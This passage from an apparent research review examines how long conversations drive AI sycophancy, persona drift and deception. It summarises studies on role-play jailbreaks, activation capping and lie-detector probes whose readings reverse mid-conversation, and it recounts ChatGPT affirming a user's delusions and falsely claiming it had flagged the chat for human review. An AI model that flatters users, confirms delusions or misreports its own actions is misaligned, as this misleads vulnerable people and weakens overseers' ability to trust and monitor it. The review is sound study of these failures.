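These rates count unearned praise and one-sided advice as failures, so they are not deception rates. They probably also overstate how often sycophancy happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one. The most common failure was giving way to pressure without new evidence, which happened in about a third of the conversations. The judge recorded no cases of a model refusing to update when the evidence called for it.

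Only 6% of the sycophantic sentences that the judge quoted were in the first reply, and the share rose with each reply to 31% in the fifth. The judge quotes the clearest failure rather than the earliest, so some failures will have begun sooner. The simulated user also builds up pressure according to the plan, so the pattern is evidence about accumulating pressure and not about length alone.

Small details of wording can also change the results. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval's finding that models give way more often when the user objects before the model answers than after. They noticed that the two milder kinds of objection named the user's preferred answer only when they came first. When they came after the answer, they only told the model that it was wrong and asked whether it was sure.

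When Gupta and colleagues added the user's preferred answer to the later objection, the share of replies giving that answer rose by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question raised the rate of giving way by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B on the same questions. In a test with free-form answers, the same change lowered the rate by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and made no real difference for Qwen3-4B.

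The audit covers three small open models and one benchmark. Gupta and colleagues accept that sycophancy exists, since the models gave in to objections of every strength. SYCON may have a similar weakness, because every objection in its debates includes a request for a concise response of about 250 words.

The finding that models fail more often as challenges accumulate is fairly well supported, because it comes from comparing turns within the same procedure. Absolute failure rates and model rankings are much less reliable, since a different judge or template could change them considerably. The studies also don't show how much of the effect is due to the length of the conversation. A researcher could test this by having the user object twice in a row in some conversations, and in others putting twenty turns about something else between the two objections.

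### Two weeks of ordinary chats

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversation histories in which nobody was pushing for an answer. They asked 38 US college students to use GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks for anything they would normally ask a chatbot. The students asked about coursework, recipes, travel, money and their own wellbeing. Each student had a single continuous conversation, with an average of 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to the car buyer's situation.

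The researchers then tested five models on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, forum users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it suggested no fault. GPT-4o labelled the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 82% of the time.

Each model answered in four conditions:

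- It had no earlier context.
- It had a synthetic history as long as a student's real one, made of unrelated machine-written chats about facts and writing tasks.
- It had a student's real conversation.
- It had a memory profile that the researchers had distilled from the conversation, with an instruction to personalise the reply.

The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context, and the estimated change in percentage points when a real conversation or a memory profile was added.

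| Model | No context | Real conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

With a memory profile, the share of cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault rose from 30% to about 75%. GPT-4.1 Mini's share rose by 16 points, but it started at 73%, so this was more than half of the largest possible increase.

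The synthetic histories raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, even though they contained nothing about the student. Two weeks of real conversation raised it no more than unrelated text of the same length did for GPT-4.1 Mini, and only about 3 points more for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the researchers had compared the real conversations only with an empty chat, they might have attributed the whole increase to familiarity.

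Llama 4 Scout's results are the least reliable. It produced gibberish with 38% of the real conversations and 55% of the synthetic ones, and the researchers left those out.

The headline figures are also estimates for only eight of the 38 students, those who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression allows the effect of context to differ by gender and political views. The differences between groups were not significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate one. The histories were also off-policy for every model except GPT-4.1 Mini, which means the other models were tested on conversations containing replies they had not written.

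It is hard to say whether the extra sycophancy was deceptive. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually found some fault when it knew nothing about the student, which suggests it could recognise the problem. But these were moral judgements with no fact to check, and a profile might give a model a legitimate reason to judge someone more kindly. A private note like the one proposed for the car conversation could help. If the model blamed the student in the note, its reassurance would look much more like deception.

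### Memory and mirrored views

The memory profiles may have had such a large effect because they came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suggest may influence a model more than the information about the user does. Instructions about the model's relationship to the user can greatly change how often it agrees. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users 93% of the time on one set of topics when the prompt cast it as a casual friend, compared with 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% when cast as an expert.

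Information about the user also seems to increase sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that all 14 models tested agreed inappropriately more often when a profile matched to the user appeared just before the question. The effect was weaker in a long context. The study attributes the risk to personal content rather than long context in general, which fits poorly with the effect of the synthetic histories on Gemini and Llama. The two studies used different models and tests, so both results could be right.

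Summarising a conversation can make a model more sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that read the plain chat history, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts the memories. For example, a summary might keep a buyer's love of a car but omit her question about cold weather. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored beliefs about a user, turning memory off substantially reduced sycophantic failures. A deception test run with memory off could therefore underestimate how often models deceive people who leave it on.

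Jain and colleagues also tested whether models tailor political explanations to the user. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student then compared an explanation written with their conversation in the context and one written without it, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their views.

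On average, the conversation did not significantly change how closely the model's explanations matched a student's views. The match became closer only when the model could work out what those views were. Very accurate inference was associated with a rise of roughly a quarter to half a point, compared with cases where the model could infer nothing. This makes sense because a model has to detect an opinion before it can mirror it, though it can flatter almost anyone without knowing much about them. Many of the students' chats were about homework or cooking and revealed little about their politics.

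The researchers did not control how much each conversation revealed, so students whose views were easy to infer may have differed from the rest in other ways. Also, choosing a policy the reader likes is deceptive only if the explanation misleads them about it.

The study compares complete conversation histories with no history, so it does not show whether sycophancy grew during the two weeks. The researchers could test this by cutting the same conversations off after 10, 30 and 90 queries and asking for the same advice each time.

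### Instructions and reminders

Telling a model to put accuracy first can greatly reduce sycophancy, but it may also make its replies cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried this, failures fell by 24 to 57 percentage points across the eight models, but the share of conversations in which Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about themselves rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem in the four models tested and still cut sycophancy by roughly half or more.

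Neither prompt changed when the failures happened. About a third of the remaining failures still came in the last of the five replies, so an instruction at the start may not be enough for a long conversation.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared a single instruction with repeated reminders in a small pilot study, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. They simulated nine users with unsupported beliefs, a milder version of the delusion cases discussed later. Each simulated user had three 12-turn conversations with an assistant. The researchers gave the assistant a safety-minded persona once in one conversation, intervened periodically to ground it in another, and did nothing in the third. Two judge models scored how far the assistant had confirmed the user's beliefs, on a scale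 from −1 to 4. The study did not measure deception.

Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). It did no better than the one-time persona, and the two differed by only 0.03 points. This suggests reminders may add little over 12 turns, but the result comes from only nine simulated users, and an initial instruction could still fade over 40 turns.

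The judges may also have been able to tell the conditions apart. Liu and colleagues removed the interventions from the transcripts before scoring, but a classifier could identify the condition from the assistant's style 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. If the judges preferred the more cautious style, the benefit of both interventions would be smaller than it appears.

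## Drift away from the assistant role

Besides giving way to the user or continuing its own pattern, the chatbot may change character. By turn 40, the car buyer's chatbot might answer less like an assistant and more like an excited friend, who could be more likely to leave out the effect of cold weather.

Early research studied characters that an operator assigns in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to sound joyful. To check whether a copy still followed its instruction at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. For the French instruction, the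 program detected the answer's language.

Over 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less and gradually began to follow its partner's. The conversation histories were benign, though some of the test questions encouraged the model to break its instruction. The study did not measure deception.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to its instructions. When a model writes a token, it divides a fixed amount of attention among all the earlier tokens. In one part of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share that went to the system prompt stayed level within each reply but dropped from one reply to the next. This shows only that attention to the system prompt and adherence to it decline together. Artificially raising the attention on the system prompt made the larger model follow its instruction for longer, but somewhat reduced its accuracy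 on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, more so in later rounds.

This explanation fits written instructions, which get further from the newest message as a conversation grows. It fits the default assistant character less well, because that character comes mainly from training and need not appear in the transcript.

### Measuring distance from the assistant

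*The Assistant Axis* treats the default assistant as one character among many and measures how far a model has moved from it. The researchers used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which wrote out reasoning before replying. For each model they did the following:

1. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and trickster, and wrote five system prompts for each role.
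2. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers in which it had not taken on the role.
3. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activations over all the words of the remaining answers.
4. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self.
5. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant.

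The result is a direction in the model's activations, which they call the Assistant Axis:

v = mean activation as the assistant − mean activation in the other roles

A reply's position on the axis is the projection ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the average of the reply's activations and v is the direction of the axis. The projection is high when the model's internal activity resembles that of the ordinary assistant and low when it resembles role-play.

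The axis seems to capture something real. When the researchers looked for the largest difference among the 275 roles, without singling out the assistant, they found almost the same direction, with the ordinary assistant near one end. Pushing a model's activations along the axis also changed its behaviour. When Qwen was cast as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its real developer. After a push away from the assistant end, it falsely claimed to have been born in São Paulo, though the researchers had caused this by altering its activations.

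### Which conversations cause drift

The researchers then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. The tested model had no system prompt and wrote its own replies. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played a user with a backstory and a topic to discuss. The conversations were benign, though users in the philosophical ones sometimes pressed the model hard to talk about its inner life.

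In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further towards the role-playing end. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

Where a reply fell on the axis depended more on the latest user message than on the model's previous position. A regression using only the meaning of that message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away.

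This kind of drift can reverse quickly. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. Qwen moved far from the assistant end, then returned after several practical questions about investing. It had answered the earlier unethical requests, but at that point it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

That is mildly reassuring for the car buyer. Her question about winter range is practical, so it should draw the chatbot back towards the assistant role even after a long talk about how much she loves the car. But the regression cannot fully separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of the conversation before it, because what a user writes depends on what came earlier.

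In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) complicate the finding that coding conversations are stable. They collected 57 long sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied a session's history up to a chosen point and added a personal question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A judge model scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant manner, in which a model says it has no preferences. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns.

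After one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler. The histories were benign, and the study measured the models' manner but did not measure deception. Nearly all the models showed almost no change on simple factual questions.

The two studies may not conflict. *The Assistant Axis* measured replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself. Such questions cause drift in other conversations too.

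Ding and colleagues also found little sign that drift increases as a session gets longer. It was already present at the first of ten points in each session and declined slightly afterwards. Histories from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real work in general rather than anything specific to one session.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Across all 57 sessions, the average loss was 0.165 points with the main judge, a Claude model, but it was indistinguishable from zero when the researchers combined that judge's scores with those of a GPT judge. The loss also varies widely between models. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.2 points, while GPT-6 hardly changed.

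### Harmful replies and activation capping

Drift matters for safety only if a model behaves worse when it is far from the assistant role. *The Assistant Axis* tested this by having a model answer an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then asking it a harmful one. The test used 2,750 opening turns, each followed by 440 harmful questions. The model gave harmful answers more often when its first reply was further from the assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

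Correlations of that size mean that position on the axis accounts for only about 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers. The character the model adopts also matters, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of a model's users affect its trust and cooperation, also notes that the axis measures movement away from the default character but not which character replaces it. A frank friend and a dishonest salesman could be equally far from the assistant, so the axis alone would be a poor measure of deception.

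The harmful questions in this test were also adversarial, and the system prompt had assigned the roles. The best evidence that benign drift leads to bad replies comes from a few conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were uncovering a theory of AI sentience, even after the user mentioned their family was worried. In another, Llama told a lonely user that it had never interacted with anyone like them. Llama had no memory of other users to compare this one with, so the reply is arguably deceptive. The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such replies occur.

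To prevent drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. While the model writes, the software adjusts its activations by this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here τ is the minimum, and v has length 1. Suppose τ is 10. If the model's position is 7, the smaller of 7 − 10 = −3 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3v and moves the model to 10. If its position is 12, the smaller of 12 − 10 = 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

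The researchers tried many settings on Qwen and Llama. The best ones applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the minimum near the assistant's average position. The researchers tested these settings on role-playing jailbreaks, which are prompts that cast the model as a character who would comply with a harmful request. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The true reduction may be a little smaller, because the researchers chose the settings partly for their results on the same prompts.

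They also replayed the individual conversations with capping, keeping the user's messages the same. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised signs of distress that it had missed before.

These results are promising, but none of them measures deception. Capping also leaves some effects of context in place. In *Social Priors*, a difference in how much money a model predicted would change hands was 2.26 with capping and 1.77 without it. A model could probably stay close to the assistant role and still mislead the car buyer, since assistants can be sycophantic too.

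### How a conversation can reverse an internal measure of truth

Drift may also change what a model's activations mean, and so mislead the lie-detecting probes described earlier. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They first looked for a "factuality" direction:

1. They wrote yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with equal numbers of correct answers of each kind.
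2. They gave the model each question with "Yes" as its answer and again with "No", and recorded its activations at the answer.
3. They trained a simple classifier on these activations to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

The first version of the classifier failed an easy test. Its scores reversed when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model began to give reversed answers. The classifier may have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give rather than which was true. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the classifier had to find a direction that separated true from false both with and without the reversal.

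They then measured how well the direction worked at different points in a conversation, using a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)]

Here φ is the classifier's score for an answer to question q, and the sum runs over all the questions. If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect one scores −1, that question adds 3 to the margin, or subtracts 3 if a conversation swaps the two scores. A negative margin means the classifier now tends to rate false answers as more factual than true ones.

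The researchers replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic.

The model's answers changed in much the same way. The table shows how often it answered correctly:

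| Questions | Empty chat | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The "correct" answers about consciousness assume that the model has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute, so the result for chakras is easier to interpret.

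The margin also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so the effect does not depend on replaying another model's words. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin switched back and forth as the model took each side. When the researchers added a final turn in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin moved partway back.

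Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role that the conversation suggests, not forming new beliefs. Their view resembles the Bayesian account described earlier, in which each message shifts the odds between characters.

Stories had much less effect than conversations. After the model had apparently written science fiction about a civilisation inside the sun, its margin for questions about that civilisation hardly changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious moved the margin somewhat more, but still less than the conversations did. Reading or writing false statements is evidently not enough to produce the larger effect, and it seems to matter whether the model makes them as itself. But the boundary between role-play and storytelling may not be sharp. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which examined a model's internal features, suggests that the two partly share the features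 that distinguish them from the ordinary assistant.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the most dramatic ones involved role-play or jailbreaking. Their study therefore does not show that forty turns of ordinary conversation about a car would have the same effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and a 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

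### Whether a drifted falsehood is a lie

If the reversal did occur in the car conversation, a lie detector trained in fresh chats could rate the chatbot's final answer as truthful. At turn 40, the detector would still work on general facts, because the reversal affects only the conversation's topic. To find the problem, a researcher would have to test the detector on other facts about electric cars in cold weather, such as whether heating the cabin uses battery power.

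It is also unclear whether the answer would be a lie, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. If the model is now playing an enthusiastic friend, the answer may match the friend's beliefs but contradict the assistant's.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the question by convention. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They argue that users meet the same false content whatever the model's internal reason for producing it. By this standard, the final answer in the car conversation is a lie if the chatbot reliably gives the correct one in a fresh chat.

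Researchers tested eight existing detectors on three models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Many detectors failed, especially when true and false answers appeared under the same character's instructions. Some seemed to respond to whether an answer followed instructions or was likely in context, properties that often coincide with truth in the detectors' training data. A new detector, trained on simple facts that included answers conflicting with the instructions, was best at separating true from false. The models' activations therefore still carried information about the truth, though many of the older detectors missed it.

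Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found that role-play can leave the internal signal mostly intact. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, using either a system prompt or up to 32 questions and answers about the figure's life. The model answered in character, but a truth detector's scores changed little. The detector did rate falsehoods that the figure would have believed as less false than other falsehoods on similar topics. Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers also had little effect. A more thorough method of character training changed the scores somewhat more, and fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned changed them most, particularly on false claims about historical atrocities.

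These results are hard to reconcile with those of Lampinen and colleagues. Sturgeon and colleagues put the test statements in the user's message rather than the model's answer, but they report that moving them made no significant difference. Their characters also had clear historical identities, while the character in the chakra conversation developed gradually. A model may treat a role it is told to play more like a story and one that develops gradually more like itself, though neither study tested this.

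The result may also depend on which layer a detector reads. In a game studied in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), some detectors identified the correct answer from a model's middle layers, and their readings reversed only in later layers. Lampinen and colleagues, however, saw the reversal in almost every layer where they could measure factuality reliably.

When measuring drift, it is safer to rely on what the model demonstrably knew than on a detector's results. By that standard, the car buyer's final reply is still deception, whichever character wrote it, and a detector's failure to flag it would not be evidence of honesty.

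### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level as a conversation grows, although people often assume that a model gets steadily worse. They measure drift as D, the difference between the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 assign to the next words, given the same conversation. D is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it does not measure deception.

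They describe how D changes from one turn to the next with this recurrence:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The function g gives the average change in drift from its current level, D, while η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. The estimate of g is a fitted straight line, a + bD. Drift stops changing on average when a + bD = 0, so the equilibrium is D* = −a/b.

In the test used for these estimates, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while new instructions asked for a chattier style. The history was benign. For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.507 and b was −1.049, which puts the equilibrium at about 14.8. If D starts at 5 and there is no random variation, the next values are:

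- 5 + 15.507 − 1.049 × 5 ≈ 15.26
- 15.26 + 15.507 − 1.049 × 15.26 ≈ 14.76
- 14.76 + 15.507 − 1.049 × 14.76 ≈ 14.78

The fit suggests that drift was not growing, although the conversations lasted only eight turns. It gives little evidence of a force that pulls the model back to equilibrium. Because b is so close to −1, drift reaches equilibrium almost at once, and its starting value hardly matters. But b would also be close to −1 if D varied at random around 14.8, because a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one.

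The fitted effects of reminders are also mixed. In this task, the researchers restated the original requirements at turns 3 and 6. The equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version. The 8B model's b with reminders was −2.44, which implies that a value 1 point above equilibrium would fall to 1.4 points below it and then rise to 2.1 points above it. This equilibrium is unstable, so the straight line probably describes this case poorly.

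Results from a more realistic task better support Dongre and colleagues' view. The tested models played customers who wanted to change an order or book a flight. Drift stayed within a fairly narrow range. Reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered drift by 6–12% and raised a judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal by 16–27%.

Other characters keep drifting for longer. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 after 14 turns and was still falling at the end. The conversations were benign, and the study measured how well the models stayed in character, not how often they deceived.

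The researchers suggest the difference may come from the setting. A customer service agent keeps asking about the order or flight, which brings the conversation back to the model's goal, while the friend's later messages never restated the student's character. Whatever the reason, an evaluator can't assume that drift has settled by turn 8 or turn 14, but testing at several points would show whether it has.

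### When to repeat the instructions

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* also compared ways to slow the decline. In some conversations, the researchers sent reminders on a fixed schedule. In others, they sent one only when the ratings had moved far enough from their starting point. A reminder was either two sentences telling the model to remember its persona or the whole description again. A further version used a separate model to compare the student's recent behaviour with the starting ratings and write a specific correction. The table shows average ratings over 200 conversations for each method:

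| Method | First rating | Final rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after detecting drift gave no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. By the time the ratings had moved enough to trigger a reminder, much of the drift had already happened.

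The content of the message mattered much more. Specific corrections worked best by far, but the model that wrote them could see the student's scores on the same 18 items that determined the final result. The corrections may therefore have raised those scores without making the student more convincing in other ways.

The benefit of a reminder also faded quickly. When the full description was repeated on a fixed schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points from one measurement to the next if there was a reminder in between, and fell by 5.2 points if there wasn't. Part of this gap reflects the steep decline at the start, before any reminders. The model could see each reminder for only one reply, so the effect might last longer if the reminder stayed in the conversation history.

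Ding and colleagues tested a reminder of the default assistant role, about 78 tokens long, which stated among other things that the model was an AI with no aesthetic preferences. Using it once restored the usual manner in nearly all the models, and the effect didn't detectably fade over the periods tested. But the reminder practically stated the answers that the judge would reward. On separate formatting tasks, it did no better than a message with the same structure that didn't mention the model's character.

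These experiments are only indirect evidence about honesty, but they suggest that telling the car buyer's chatbot to remember it is an honest assistant may do less than telling it to mention any serious drawback it knows of. Repeating the instruction may also add little, as in the earlier pilot study of users with unsupported beliefs.

### Conversations between two models

Drift can be more extreme when no person is involved. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic exchanges with very few words. This happened possibly because each copy replied with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown, so that a small tendency grew with every reply.

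In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for similar patterns in debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then compared where the debates ended. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a different region from other models' replies, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. The pattern also appeared when the models discussed the topic without assigned sides.

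When two different models debated, they usually moved towards each other. Their final replies were 23.6% closer together on average than when each model debated a copy of itself. One model often moved further than the other. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it does with a copy of itself and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's usual region, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67.

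Habits of speech spread in the same way. Claude Haiku led its partners to comment more on the conversation, while Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 led theirs to flatter more. Some models' opinions became more neutral in both roles, while Grok 4.1 kept to an extreme position throughout. The study measured style and stated opinions, not deception, and the conversation histories were benign.

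The spread of flattery could distort studies in which a language model plays the user, including most of the long-conversation experiments described so far. If the simulated car buyer tends to flatter, the chatbot may flatter more in return, and a researcher could mistake the buyer's influence for the chatbot's own drift. *The Assistant Axis* guarded against this by using three different models as the user. Ko and Geiping's results suggest that other studies should do the same.

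## Long conversations with deployed chatbots

Most of the experiments so far used simulated users or scripted histories. Records of deployed chatbots show what happens when real people talk to them for hours or weeks. A detailed case can establish that a chatbot misled someone, but measuring how often that happens requires a broad sample.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT a harmless question about the number pi. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he spent 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. It took him about three weeks to stop believing this.

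Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). The transcripts run to more than a million words. ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he could not die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to alert the US National Security Agency. The conversation history was benign, and Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real. ChatGPT assured him each time that it was.

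Google's Gemini eventually helped him see through it. That doesn't show what ChatGPT knew, because Gemini is a different model and had not taken part in the conversation. A better test would be to describe the formula neutrally to the same version of ChatGPT in a new chat.

Adler also ran some of the replies through classifiers, automatic labelling tools OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built to study users' emotional wellbeing. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement". More than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique, Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. These figures measure sycophancy, not deception. They are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same classifiers flag an ordinary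 chat, and a single percentage can't show whether the agreement grew over the three weeks.

### False claims about reporting the conversation

The clearest deception came at the end, after Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion. He told it that OpenAI needed to know, and it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he asked whether that was true, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident.

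ChatGPT had no way to do any of this. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a feature, and OpenAI confirmed it had not. Brooks then wrote to the support team, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

These claims are a clearer example of deception than the mathematics. Judging a formula takes expertise, and a model can make an honest mistake about one. Whether ChatGPT can file a report is a fact about the product, and OpenAI has settled the question.

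It is harder to say whether the model knew, and the answer differs between the claims. ChatGPT said that it had triggered a flag manually. It had no tool for doing so, so its context cannot have held any record of the action. This claim is therefore deception, like the chatbot's claim that it looked up a road test. The claim about the automatic flag is closer to a hallucination, because ChatGPT cannot see whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a conversation. That claim could even have been true by luck.

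Neither claim shows an intention to mislead. The model may have written what a helpful company representative would say to an upset customer. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features, which would also make a good experiment. If a model given that list still claimed to have filed a report, ignorance of its features could no longer explain the claim.

It is also unclear whether the three weeks of conversation contributed to this promise. ChatGPT might have made the same one to someone who asked it to report itself in the first message.

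### OpenAI's statement on long interactions

In August 2025, three months after Brooks's conversation, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, the company wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point a user who mentions suicide to a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules.

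This admission is significant because OpenAI can see far more long conversations than any outside researcher. But the post gives no figures on how quickly the safeguards weaken, and it is about responses to people in distress rather than deception.

A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, the company said that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that year it reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not explained in detail how it identified problematic exchanges, and that it had warned that later figures might not be comparable.

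In May 2026 OpenAI described new training to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually. It also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another in rare, high-risk cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in simulated long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% where the user might harm others. The post doesn't give the rates before and after. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The post also compares the model with and without the updates, not long conversations with short ones, so it can't show whether the gap OpenAI described in August has closed.

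Adler has urged caution about such reports. In a passage quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, he notes that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

### Chat logs from 19 people

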